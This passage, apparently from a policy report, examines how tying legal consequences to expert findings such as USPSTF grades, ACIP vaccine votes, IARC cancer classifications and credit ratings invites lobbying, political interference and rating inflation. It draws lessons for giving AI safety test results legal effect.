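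The exception also left the Task Force's members and the text of its recommendation unchanged. Congress openly changed only the legal consequence of one finding. In 2016 the Task Force again gave mammograms for women in their forties a C, and Congress extended the exception. In 2024 it gave a B to screening every two years from age 40, citing rising cancer rates among younger women and new modeling. This was roughly what its critics had wanted, but the new evidence is enough to explain the change. The Task Force had kept its C grade for years despite criticism, but this does not prove that it could withstand the pressure of a binding grade, because the exception already protected women's coverage whatever grade it gave.

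### Lobbying once the grades counted

Interest groups quickly saw that the Task Force's position had changed, and began to read its clinical grades as a list of insurance benefits. In April 2010 ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, noted in *Highlights of USPSTF in the Affordable Care Act* that the law "elevates USPSTF's significance", because insurers would have to pay the whole cost of services graded A or B. It planned to keep pressing for a "more transparent and inclusive process". In July the Men's Health Network, an advocacy group, pointed out that 37 states required insurers to cover prostate cancer screening, yet the new federal list left it out.

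The most direct attempt to change who sat on the panel came later, over prostate screening. In 2012 the Task Force gave the standard blood test a D grade. That year Representative Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would have involved specialists and patient representatives in the panel's work, and the main American association of urologists backed it. Blackburn reintroduced versions in later sessions, but Congress never passed one.

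The coverage rule cannot be the whole reason for that campaign. The blood test had never had an A or B grade, so the D grade took away no free coverage under section 2713, and state mandates stayed in place. Urologists also had clinical and financial reasons to object to advice against the test. But a seat on the panel was worth more after 2010, because a future B grade would require insurers across the country to pay for the test.

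The Task Force has long kept cost out of its grades because an A or B triggers coverage, although the statute allows it to consider cost, as the health research association AcademyHealth explains in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). This protects the grades from insurers who would like an expensive service to get a C. But it also prevents the panel from telling employers when a small benefit comes at an enormous cost, which a purely advisory body could do without disrupting anyone's coverage.

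### The Task Force since 2025

In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the health secretary's authority over the Task Force in *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, a case about the coverage rule. The health department abruptly canceled the panel's July meeting. A government shutdown prevented the November one, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). Around May 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed two of the panel's leaders, and in September he filled half of its 16 seats, as Gleeson (2026) reports in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*.

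The panel resumed its deliberations in November 2026 after a gap of more than 18 months, according to The Cancer Letter's *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year* (2026). AcademyHealth thought the members did well because they kept asking whether each service helped people who were not already at raised risk, but it criticized the officials around them. Members told the Washington Post that health department officials had edited a recommendation on cervical cancer screening, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. When members asked to send the text back for public comment, officials replied that the changes were editorial. The members disagreed. Outsiders cannot judge who is right because the department has not published the two versions side by side.

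On the second day, staff of the federal agency that supports the panel brought in three specialists to argue for wider screening. All three disclosed advisory ties to drug companies, and nobody had commissioned a systematic review of the evidence to compare with their talks. The department says the presentations do not influence topics or outcomes. All 16 members also serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas candidates used to be asked to sell the investments that created the conflict. The agency's director says members' financial conflicts will stay confidential.

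This looks like politicization of the text, and it also leaves a risk of capture, because companies that sell tests stand to gain from an A or B grade. There is no evidence so far that a grade has changed. The three recommendations before the November meeting were drafts from the previous panel, so the first grades the new members develop themselves will be better evidence.

### How ACIP's votes changed

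IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reports that ACIP began in 1964, came under the federal law on advisory committees in 1972, and has decided the list for Vaccines for Children since 1993. The maker of a vaccine added to that list gains a very large customer. In 2000, the staff of a House committee criticized ACIP for letting members with ties to manufacturers take part in its decisions. This criticism supports the idea that industry had an interest in the committee, though companies would have valued its approval before 1993 too, because doctors followed its advice.

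In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee, accusing it of conflicts of interest and of approving every vaccine it reviewed. Within two days he named eight replacements. The new panel included vaccine skeptics (Kovac 2026, *RFK, Jr. is turning his attention to another vital health advisory group*).

At its first meeting that same month, the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that Kennedy had written a book against. In September it stopped recommending a combined shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox and favored separate shots instead. It also dropped the general recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines and left the decision to patients and clinicians. In December it did the same for the hepatitis B dose given at birth to babies whose mothers test negative.

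The effect on coverage was smaller than the headlines suggested. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* lists seven changes in 2025, of which three expanded what insurers must cover, two narrowed it and two left it unchanged. The old committee had voted for two of the three expansions in April, before its dismissal. After the two votes that narrowed coverage, insurers still had to cover single-dose flu shots and the separate childhood vaccines as alternatives. Insurers must also pay for vaccines left to an individual decision with a clinician, because that counts as a recommendation.

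In January 2026 the CDC itself cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children, after President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries. In *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity and Could Lead to Coverage Headaches*, Killelea and Giovannelli count six vaccines that officials moved from a universal recommendation to an individual decision without new evidence. They warn that some insurers have failed to pay for vaccines in that category since ACIP created it in 2019, regardless of what the law requires.

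This went beyond pressure, because the committee's findings changed after its members were replaced, while the research on the vaccines stayed much the same. As Kennedy's defenders can point out, an elected president's health secretary is entitled to change vaccine policy. But he could have done so by overruling the old committee in his own name. By choosing new members instead, he obtained a similar policy in the form of expert advice.

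The CDC director's power to reject a vote did little to slow this. The White House fired the director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve ACIP's recommendations, which Kennedy denied. An acting director adopted the later votes. Requiring an official to review the advice before it takes effect offers little protection if the same officeholder can replace both the advisers and the reviewer.

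### The court order and the empty committee

After the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, Judge Brian Murphy ruled on March 16, 2026, that Kennedy had broken the law requiring balanced advisory committees and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. The order blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the votes taken under Kennedy and stopped the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.

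The administration appealed only the part about the appointees. At a hearing on October 6, its lawyer argued that the order left ACIP without enough members to meet, because a court might block any new ones too. The chief judge of the appeals court doubted that Murphy had explained the legal basis for blocking the 13 appointees. The medical groups had argued in June that the health department was to blame for months of delay, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

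ACIP did not meet in the months after the ruling. According to IDSA Reporter, the department gave it a new charter in June with a narrower role in recommending vaccines, and nominations for new members are open until December 31, 2026. The lawsuit thus restored the old recommendations but left nobody in place to update them.

### Did the link cause the purge?

The timing suggests that the link between ACIP's votes and insurance coverage was not the only cause of the committee's dismissal. Those votes had governed free vaccines for children for 32 years, and private coverage for 15, before any secretary dismissed the whole committee. The secretary who did so was a longtime critic of vaccines who had taken charge of the department four months earlier.

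Kennedy's other actions also suggest that he objected to the advice itself. On May 27, 2025, before he changed ACIP and without waiting for it to vote, he announced that the government no longer recommended COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In January 2026 he appointed new members to a federal autism committee, whose advice does not bind insurers. Most of ACIP's votes in 2025 left free coverage intact, which suggests that ending it was not his main aim for the committee.

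Yet the link between ACIP's advice and insurance coverage probably made the committee more worth controlling. A secretary can change private insurers' duties by directing the CDC, but ACIP decides which vaccines the Vaccines for Children program covers, and its recommendations trigger coverage for adults in traditional Medicaid. If the committee had been purely advisory, Kennedy could have published his own schedule and left the old members to protest. Its legal powers gave him a reason to replace them instead. The government fought for its appointees but abandoned their votes, which fits this reading, although it may simply have expected a new panel to vote the same way again.

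The Task Force is somewhat better evidence for the link between legal effect and politicization. Kennedy had no comparable history of campaigning against cancer screening, and the panel's grades mattered to him as secretary largely because of the coverage they required. But the reported edits on race and ethnicity match a campaign the administration has waged across the government, including against documents with no legal force. Kennedy also acted on both panels, so they are not independent tests.

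A comparison across time gives this rough picture:

| Panel | Before the link | After the link | Change in findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force | Officials could ignore it, though mammography advice was already explosive | Lobbying over grades and seats from 2010; control by the secretary from 2025 | Reported edits to text, but no grade shown to have changed through pressure |
| ACIP | Manufacturers had reason to seek its approval | Ordinary disputes over conflicts for three decades, then the purge of 2025 | Yes, after the members changed |

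This evidence suggests that giving a panel's advice legal effect makes the panel more valuable to people who want something from it, but a determined hostile official may be a much greater risk. That should worry anyone planning to give AI safety findings legal effect, because they cannot choose who will run the government in 15 years.

### What the coverage was worth

The benefits of these links complicate the case against them. The health department estimated in 2022 that about 150 million Americans with private insurance were entitled to free preventive care under the act. Roughly half of American children qualify for Vaccines for Children, which Congress created after a measles epidemic spread among children who had missed their shots.

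Those totals overstate what the links added. Many employers already paid for vaccines and screening before 2010, and a person entitled to a free test may never take it. Still, Medicare used to depart from the Task Force's advice, which suggests that advice alone would have reached fewer people. Congress could also have listed the services in the statute, as it did for Medicare Part B, but then it would have had to vote on each new vaccine. It added the first of Part B's four vaccines in 1981 and the fourth in 2020.

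Suppose, very crudely, that a link delivers the same benefit every year its panel works well and nothing in a year when the panel is captured. The private insurance link would then have 15 good years to weigh against the years since 2025, and the good years would outnumber the bad for a long time to come. But this count omits the harm that a bad recommendation can do to people who trust it, and the work of rebuilding a panel once families have stopped believing what it publishes.

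### How the damage spreads

If a purely advisory panel goes wrong, doctors and insurers can turn to other sources. Once the law ties coverage to the panel's advice, any new advice automatically applies to programs whose managers never chose it. Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) affect private plans, Medicaid, Medicare's drug benefit and vaccine purchases for children. State laws also cite them, including some that determine which vaccines pharmacists may give. Because of those laws, the pharmacy chain CVS required prescriptions for COVID-19 shots in several states in August 2025, before the remade committee had voted on those vaccines.

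When a panel stalls, its old recommendations remain in force, so existing coverage continues, but new products are delayed. In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's recommendation process had stopped, according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026). The updated COVID-19 vaccine for the winter of 2026–27 also went without the usual ACIP recommendation, according to *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?* (McCrear and Goad, 2026).

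Older people have some protection because Congress wrote flu and COVID-19 vaccines into Medicare Part B by name. No such fallback exists for a new kind of vaccine, or for a child in a program that follows ACIP's list. IDSA Reporter recounts that Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference in the fall of 2026 that ACIP could not even consider an extra early dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak.

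### Workarounds by insurers and states

Insurers acted first to limit the damage. AHIP, their trade association, announced that health plans would keep paying in full through the end of 2026 for every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of September 1, 2025. AHIP's members cover more than 200 million people, according to KFF. The pledge ties coverage to the recommendations in place just before the remade panel's more contentious votes, instead of to the panel's current recommendations. It is voluntary and temporary, and it cannot include vaccines approved in 2026.

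In September 2026, several medical societies tried to supply the missing updates by publishing their own advice on flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines for the coming winter, as Stein (2026) reports in *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum*. Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, called this kind of effort a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP. Their advice also has no effect under section 2713.

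By December 2025, eight states had moved to require vaccine coverage beyond the federal minimum, without necessarily following the current list from the federal Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). California, for example, adopted ACIP's recommendations of January 1, 2025 as its baseline and let its health department update them with advice from medical societies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. According to Killelea and Giovannelli, Illinois made a narrower change, clarifying by regulation that insurers must pay in full for services recommended on the basis of an individual decision between patient and clinician.

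When a law gives legal effect to a different body's advice, the pressure shifts to that body. A vaccine maker that once had reason to influence ACIP now has reason to influence the pediatricians' committee, which, unlike a federal committee, has no duty to meet in public. California's arrangement puts a state official between the societies and the insurers, so a company or a governor would have to influence that official as well.

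State rules also don't reach most people with employer insurance. Federal law bars states from regulating the health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover 67% of this group. Only ACIP, not a state or insurer, can change the list of vaccines for the Vaccines for Children program.

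## Cancer classifications that trigger warnings and lawsuits

Unlike the American health panels, which answer to the same government that gave their advice legal effect, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) answers to a council of participating governments. It is part of the World Health Organization (WHO) and is based in Lyon. Yet when its experts call a chemical a probable carcinogen, California puts that chemical on a list of substances "known to the state to cause cancer", and American lawyers can cite the classification to juries. Both happened with glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup.

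### Hazard and risk

For each review, IARC convenes a Working Group of outside scientists. They read the published studies on people, on laboratory animals and on how the agent acts in the body, then assign the agent to a group. The numbers below come from a copy of IARC's September 2018 list on the website Certifico.

| Group | Meaning | Usual evidence | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient in humans | 120 |
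| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited in humans, sufficient in animals | 82 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited in humans, or sufficient only in animals | 302 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Inadequate in humans, inadequate or limited in animals | 501 |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | Points to no effect | 1 |

IARC's *Preamble* (2019), the rulebook for these reviews, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. The Working Groups assess only hazard, so a group number shows how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how dangerous the agent is in ordinary use. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking causes far more cancer. The *Preamble* also rules out recommendations on regulation or legislation and leaves those decisions to governments.

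### How California turns a classification into a warning

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of carcinogens, and it incorporates a section of the state Labor Code that covers substances IARC lists as human or animal carcinogens. This reference is dynamic, so it includes substances that IARC classifies later. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) maintains the list, but the Ninth Circuit explained in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023) that its role for these substances is only "ministerial". If IARC's classification meets the criteria, OEHHA must list the chemical even if its own scientists disagree.

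Starting a year after the listing, any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes someone in California to the chemical. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Prosecutors can enforce this duty, as can any private person who first gives notice. The state attorney general can declare a private suit meritless, but the plaintiff may go ahead anyway. One California appeals court criticized "bounty hunters" who bring such suits for the fees.

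A business is exempt from the duty if it proves that the exposure poses no significant risk, meaning no more than one cancer case per 100,000 people exposed at that level for a lifetime. OEHHA publishes safe levels for some chemicals, and its *Glyphosate* page gives 1,100 micrograms a day. California law therefore considers the dose, but the business must prove that the exposure is low enough, if necessary in court and with hired experts.

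### Glyphosate in the California courts

In March 2015 a Working Group of 17 scientists put glyphosate in Group 2A, citing limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. OEHHA had twice studied glyphosate in drinking water and concluded that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard, but in September 2015 it announced that it would list the chemical. OEHHA's *Glyphosate to be Listed under Proposition 65 as Known to the State* reports that the agency received 9,183 comments. Because the decision was ministerial, no argument about the science could have changed it. The listing took effect on July 7, 2017.

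Monsanto sued in state court and complained in its *Petition for Review* that the listing rested solely on IARC's view, without independent review by California. The state courts rejected this argument. According to Midpage's summary of the 2018 appeals ruling, voters had settled the basic policy and left IARC only a question of fact, and the exemption for insignificant risks was one safeguard. The National Law Review's *California Court Upholds Labor Code Listing Mechanism Monsanto Glyphosate Case* reports that the court also noted that voters had turned to outside lists partly because they felt state agencies had failed to protect them. On this reading, IARC's independence from California politics was a reason to rely on it.

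Monsanto had also alleged that IARC's procedure and choice of experts were flawed. The judges held that due process protections did not apply, because listing a chemical is more like making a law than deciding a case. A company that thought the finding was wrong could therefore contest only its consequence in California, not the finding itself.

Monsanto and a coalition of farm groups challenged the warning in federal court, arguing that it forced them to say something they believed was false. A judge blocked the warning in February 2018, more than four months before the duty was due to begin, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a permanent ban by two votes to one in November 2023. American governments can fairly easily require companies to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but other compelled statements must pass a stricter test. The majority held that shoppers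 would take "known" at face value, although its legal meaning in the state was much broader. It also rejected a longer warning that gave both IARC's classification and the contrary view of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She wanted the trial court to examine the state's newest wording first, and she criticized the majority for judging the overall message instead of asking whether the text was accurate. Glyphosate remains on California's list, but the state cannot enforce the warning.

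### The Roundup lawsuits

IARC's classification also "touched off a flood of lawsuits" against Monsanto by people with cancer, according to Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Considers Blocking Lawsuits Alleging Weed Killer Causes Cancer*. By April 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 100,000 suits, and Monsanto's owner, Bayer, had spent about $11 billion on settlements. In these cases the classification was only evidence, which jurors could weigh against the views of the many regulators who disagreed with it.

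John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years when he sued in Missouri in 2019, blaming it for his non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. The jury rejected his claims of negligence and defective design, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS holds FIFRA expressly preempts state law failure to warn claims*.

On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the award in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* by a 7–2 vote. Federal law bars states from imposing pesticide labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not lawfully add one without the agency's approval. The majority treated a verdict requiring such a warning as a forbidden state requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented,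 arguing that federal law itself prohibits labels that omit necessary warnings, so Missouri's requirement added nothing to federal law. The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and states may still ban it.

In the commentary *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, Ebner (2026) welcomes the Supreme Court's decision as effectively ending all unresolved failure-to-warn suits over Roundup. Experts quoted before the ruling expected a win for Monsanto to narrow its liability in tens of thousands of cases, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

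The ruling also changes whom people have reason to influence. The EPA's judgment about a label now blocks this kind of claim in every state, so anyone who wants a cancer warning on a pesticide has to persuade the EPA. People can petition the agency and then go to court, whereas they cannot appeal an IARC classification. In 2022, federal judges threw out part of an EPA decision on glyphosate.

The cancer classification had a larger financial effect as evidence in lawsuits than through the automatic listing. Jurors were free to reject the evidence, but it contributed to billions of dollars in settlements, while the warning duty that resulted from the listing never took effect. Someone who estimates the pressure on a testing center from the wording of statutes alone could therefore badly underestimate it.

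### The campaign against IARC

Monsanto expected an unfavorable result and prepared for it. In a February 2015 plan later disclosed in litigation, a month before the classification, the company proposed to "orchestrate outcry with IARC decision", according to GMWatch's *Corporate power not public interest at root of upcoming science committee hearing*. U.S. Right to Know's *Monsanto relied on these partners to attack top cancer scientists* reports that the plan named Sense About Science, a British charity, as a possible leader of the industry's response. In June 2015 Monsanto planned "significant outreach within the US government" and planned to seek a "clarification" from the WHO, according to GMWatch's *Documents detail Monsanto efforts to fight IARC cancer researchers*.

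GMWatch and U.S. Right to Know campaign against companies like Monsanto. *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), the most official account, was written by the Democratic minority staff of the House Science Committee and also covers ghostwritten research and front groups. All three groups chose what to highlight, but they quote Monsanto's own files, so there is no serious doubt that the plans existed.

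Republicans in Congress questioned IARC's methods and its American funding. Representatives Lamar Smith and Andy Biggs wrote to IARC's director about the glyphosate review. In December 2017 Smith, who chaired the House Science Committee, warned that if IARC did not supply a witness, the committee might have to consider whether taxpayers should keep paying for the reviews. The threat was serious because the United States was IARC's largest funder, according to GMWatch's *New Monsanto Papers reveal ghostwriting for members of US Congress*. The committee held a hearing on February 6, 2018. GMWatch also alleges that Monsanto supplied talking points for the congressional letters. If so, the episode was an attempt at both capture and politicization, though members of Congress could also have had honest doubts about the science.

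### The critics' case

The best-known complaint concerns unpublished data. Genetic Literacy Project's *California's Prop 65 listing of herbicide glyphosate as carcinogen goes into effect* (2017) recounts a June 2017 Reuters report that Aaron Blair, the scientist who led the 2015 review, had known of new data showing no link between glyphosate and cancer. The data came from the Agricultural Health Study, which follows American farmers and others who apply pesticides. IARC told Smith and Biggs that Blair could not have withheld anything because its rules exclude unpublished results, and that the group had considered an earlier published report from the same study.

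That is a good defense of Blair but a weaker defense of the classification, because a reader in 2015 who wanted the best current estimate would have wanted those data too. The updated results, published in a journal in late 2017, showed no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

A similar dispute arose over company-funded animal studies. The Working Group found that a published review of them gave too little detail to check the conclusions. *Five facts about IARC and the glyphosate debate*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum, reports that Robert Tarone, an industry consultant, told the House committee that these studies would have cleared glyphosate. It also reports that Christopher Portier, an American statistician, reanalyzed them and found many more tumors than the review had reported.

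The hygienists who set American workplace limits accepted company data that nobody else could see, which left them open to company influence. IARC's rule prevents that kind of influence, but it also means IARC sometimes ignores real evidence.

The EPA objected in 2018 that IARC had considered only a subset of the relevant studies, had counted tests on worms, fish and reptiles, and had not submitted its work to outside peer review. Critics also pointed to changes between a draft of the glyphosate review and the published text. IARC replied that most of the changes concerned an article that a Monsanto scientist had co-written and whose conclusions the draft had repeated. Outsiders have trouble judging such edits because IARC does not release its drafts, which it says would misrepresent the final consensus.

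Portier is also at the center of the dispute over conflicts of interest. He chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review in 2014, and he attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist while working part-time for an environmental group. He later did paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto. IARC's invited specialists are experts who can join the discussion but whose conflicts bar them from writing about the cancer data or voting on the classification. Under the 2019 Preamble, Working Group members should avoid paid consulting on an agent until the full review is published. The Preamble has no such provision for invited specialists, and it sets no limit after publication, when lawsuits may offer the most work.

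This is how a legal link can push findings toward harsher conclusions. If a classification can support thousands of lawsuits, the experts who know it best can expect offers of work from plaintiffs as well as from industry. Nobody has shown that the prospect of such work affected the 2015 result. The academic whom Monsanto sent to observe the meeting wrote afterwards, in an email quoted by Environmental Health News (2017), that the meeting had "followed the IARC guidelines".

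### Pressure over someone else's law

IARC never asked California to adopt its classifications and cannot opt out. California gives IARC no money or legal protection in return. If IARC's experts think a warning on a product would be excessive, they can prevent it only by changing a scientific conclusion.

It is harder to show that California's law caused the pressure. Monsanto also had reason to fear lawsuits, foreign bans and an upcoming European decision on whether to renew glyphosate's approval. IARC's classifications had triggered listings in California for decades, usually without a campaign on this scale. In the 1990s, Philip Morris worked to undermine an IARC study of secondhand smoke, mainly because it feared smoking restrictions. The commercial importance of the product explains these fights better than any single law does.

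IARC had to defend its budget in Washington while voters in California and juries in several states decided what legal and financial consequences its classifications would have.

### A hazard finding used to warn about risk

California changed the meaning of IARC's finding in two ways. It turned "probably carcinogenic" into "known to the state to cause cancer", and it used a conclusion about what glyphosate can do at some dose as the basis for a warning about products people buy. The Ninth Circuit observed that no agency had concluded that glyphosate poses a cancer risk at real-world exposures, a question IARC does not address.

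But the mismatch is smaller than the company's lawyers suggested. IARC's own Preamble states that finding a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or through a risk assessment. California could have followed that sequence by having OEHHA estimate a safe dose first and requiring warnings only above it. Instead, it made businesses prove that their products were safe enough, under threat of private lawsuits. The burden of proof and the word "known" caused most of the harm, and California could change both without IARC changing anything.

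The same mistake is easy to make with AI tests. When CAISI tests a model without its usual safeguards, it measures what the model can do. A purchasing officer deciding whether to buy model M needs to know how likely the version on sale, with its safeguards in place, is to help an attacker. If a rule banned M because of a test without safeguards, the developer would have a fair objection as well as a commercial reason to fight the ban. The developer might then press CAISI to test only the version with safeguards, and researchers would lose information about what M could do if those safeguards failed.

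### Whether IARC changed

IARC has not withdrawn or softened its classification of glyphosate. It did revise its Preamble in January 2019, after an advisory group of 21 experts met in November 2018, nine months after the House hearing. The group considered written public comments, and the revision formalized practices already in use, according to IARC (2019).

The most visible change was to the title of the reviews, which now refers to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards" instead of the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks". IARC's earlier Preamble had already emphasized hazard, so the new title described the reviews more accurately without changing the method much. IARC also dropped Group 4, which held a single agent. Critics wanted IARC to take account of ordinary doses, but it did not make that change.

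The 2019 rules address the dispute over company studies. They let manufacturers of products such as pesticides make unpublished studies public through regulators before a meeting, so that the Working Group can consider them. If Monsanto's complaints contributed to this provision, they improved the evidence, and a critic with no stake in glyphosate could have asked for the same thing.

IARC has also continued to classify products made by powerful companies. In July 2023 it put the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B. On the same day, a separate international committee on food additives announced that it saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake, so the public got the hazard finding and the risk assessment together. Pressure may still have affected which agents IARC chose to review or how cautiously its experts voted, and this would be hard to detect because the drafts are kept private.

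## Ratings, alerts and appraisals that move money

Credit ratings, which are private companies' opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay, are easier to check than cancer classifications because a bond either defaults or it doesn't. American regulators have long used them to decide which bonds financial institutions may own and how much capital they must keep to absorb losses. When the rules changed, researchers could compare what the same grade had meant before and after. Medicine appraisals in England and the World Health Organization's 2009 declaration of a flu pandemic can't be measured this way, but both also committed governments to spend money based on expert opinion.

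### How ratings became law

John Moody published his first ratings of railroad bonds in 1909 for investors, who bought them in manuals. Regulators began to use ratings in the 1930s. In 1936 the Treasury Department barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" called speculative, as Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) recount in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*

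The link became much stronger on June 26, 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital rules to ratings. Brokers had to discount the value of the bonds they owned by an amount that depended on the bonds' ratings. To stop firms from setting up their own friendly agencies, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized" organizations. It admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch at once, without publishing specific criteria. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more, and mergers absorbed all four into the original three. Other regulators copied the approach.

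The effect was automatic, since no official reviewed a grade before it changed a broker's capital. But on the same day, companies began to need the agencies' ratings for legal reasons, and it became very hard for new competitors to enter the market. Both changes helped the agencies, and any study of 1975 measures them together.

### Whether ratings inflated after 1975

Behr and colleagues compared the ratings Moody's had in place at the end of May 1975 with those it gave new bonds between July 1975 and December 1978, and counted defaults through 1987. If the new rules had made no difference, bonds with the same grade should have defaulted equally often in both groups.

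The newer bonds' raw default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher than the older group's 2.18%. The gap was somewhat smaller but still clear among bonds with the same grade. When the researchers followed each group for ten years instead, the gap was between 5.3 and 5.8 points. It was 2.8 points when they limited the older group to ratings from the 42 months before the rule.

The pattern near the main legal threshold is more suspicious. Baa was the lowest "investment grade" rating, so a company just below it had the most to gain from a generous rating. According to *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, the published version of the study, companies that Moody's first rated Baa after the rule were 19% more likely to fall into the speculative grades later. However, defaults did not increase more for Baa companies than for others. Moody's had become more generous across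 the whole scale but kept its grades in the right order, with Baa bonds still riskier than A bonds.

The researchers repeated the comparison with false dates, in September 1973 and April 1977, and found no significant change. That makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out that a different kind of borrower came to the market from mid-1975 and then suffered more in the recession of 1981–82 than an honest analyst could have predicted. The study also has no comparison group of ratings unaffected by the new rules. Still, it is better evidence that legal effect can change findings than anything from the chemical limits or the vaccine committee, because it compares the findings with what later happened.

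Nobody had to lobby Moody's for this to happen. Behr and colleagues argue that an agency with guaranteed customers had less to lose from a wrong grade. They found more ratings inflation among smaller companies that defaulted, whose failures would embarrass the agency less. The law professor Frank Partnoy had gone further in 1999, arguing that agencies with this "regulatory license" no longer needed to produce valuable information. A legal link can therefore weaken the incentive to be accurate even if no one tries to influence the result.

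### What legal recognition was worth

A later change gives a cleaner measure of the value of legal effect. In February 2003 the SEC approved the ratings of a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in investment rules. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied companies that DBRS rated differently from the other approved agencies. After the approval, investors demanded less interest from companies that DBRS rated more favorably, with a reduction of 0.39 percentage points for one extra notch, the smallest step on the rating scale.

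On $100 million of debt, that is $390,000 a year. The effect came mainly from cases where DBRS rated more generously than its rivals, which makes sense if investors were using its ratings to satisfy a rule. This supports the first premise of the argument against legal links, that they make a finding more valuable. It doesn't show that DBRS changed any rating to exploit its new status.

### Who pays for the opinion

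Bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, which could inflate those ratings even if they had no legal effect. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974, a year before the SEC's rule. Behr and colleagues therefore checked whether Moody's had become more generous in response to Standard & Poor's change. The ratings Moody's gave between July 1974 and May 1975 performed no worse than its earlier ones, so Standard & Poor's change probably wasn't the cause of the inflation.

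But Moody's was already charging issuers when its ratings gained their new legal weight. The rule might have done less damage if investors had been paying. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, studied an agency paid by investors, which Behr and colleagues identify as Egan-Jones. After the SEC approved it, the agency kept reporting good and bad news evenly and promptly. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the source of an agency's income matters more than its legal status.

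The two studies are compatible. Legal demand for ratings can free an agency from the need to be accurate, and whoever pays the agency then influences the ratings it gives. Investors are a good influence only while they want accurate ratings, and capital rules can make them prefer inflated ones. A life insurer that buys an overrated bond, for example, earns the high interest of a risky investment while holding only the small reserve required for a safe one.

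A government testing center collects no fee from the developer of model M, but it needs the developer's cooperation, which could influence it in a similar way to a fee.

### Why buyers may accept an empty rating

Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, explain how ratings can stay inflated even when investors understand the rating agency's incentives. In their model, the agency decides how carefully to investigate companies. Rules that favor highly rated bonds always increase the number of such bonds in this model, but they can make ratings either more or less informative.

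Suppose 100 companies each want to sell a bond. Sixty are sound, and each of their bonds creates $3 million in value. Forty are unsound, and each of their bonds destroys $4.5 million, so the whole batch breaks even. A rating agency can test all the companies for $50 million and charge issuers for whatever value a top grade adds. If it tests carefully and gives top grades only to sound companies, it earns 60 × 3 − 50, or $130 million. If it skips the tests and gives every company a top grade, investors learn nothing from the grades, so the agency earns nothing.

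Now suppose a capital rule makes every top-rated bond worth an extra y million dollars to its buyer. The agency earns 130 + 60y from careful testing and 100y from giving everyone top grades. Once y passes 3.25, it earns more by testing no one. Investors know the grade carries no information, but they still pay for it because the regulator accepts it.

A modest legal advantage can have the opposite effect by paying for tests that nobody would otherwise run. If each unsound bond lost $10 million and the tests cost $200 million, an agency whose ratings had no legal effect would lose $20 million by testing. With an advantage of $1 million per top-rated bond, it would earn $40 million by testing and lose money by giving every bond a top grade. Problems arise when the legal advantage becomes large compared with the harm from a bad bond.

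A federal agency that already relies on M might likewise accept a favorable finding without looking closely at how the testers reached it.

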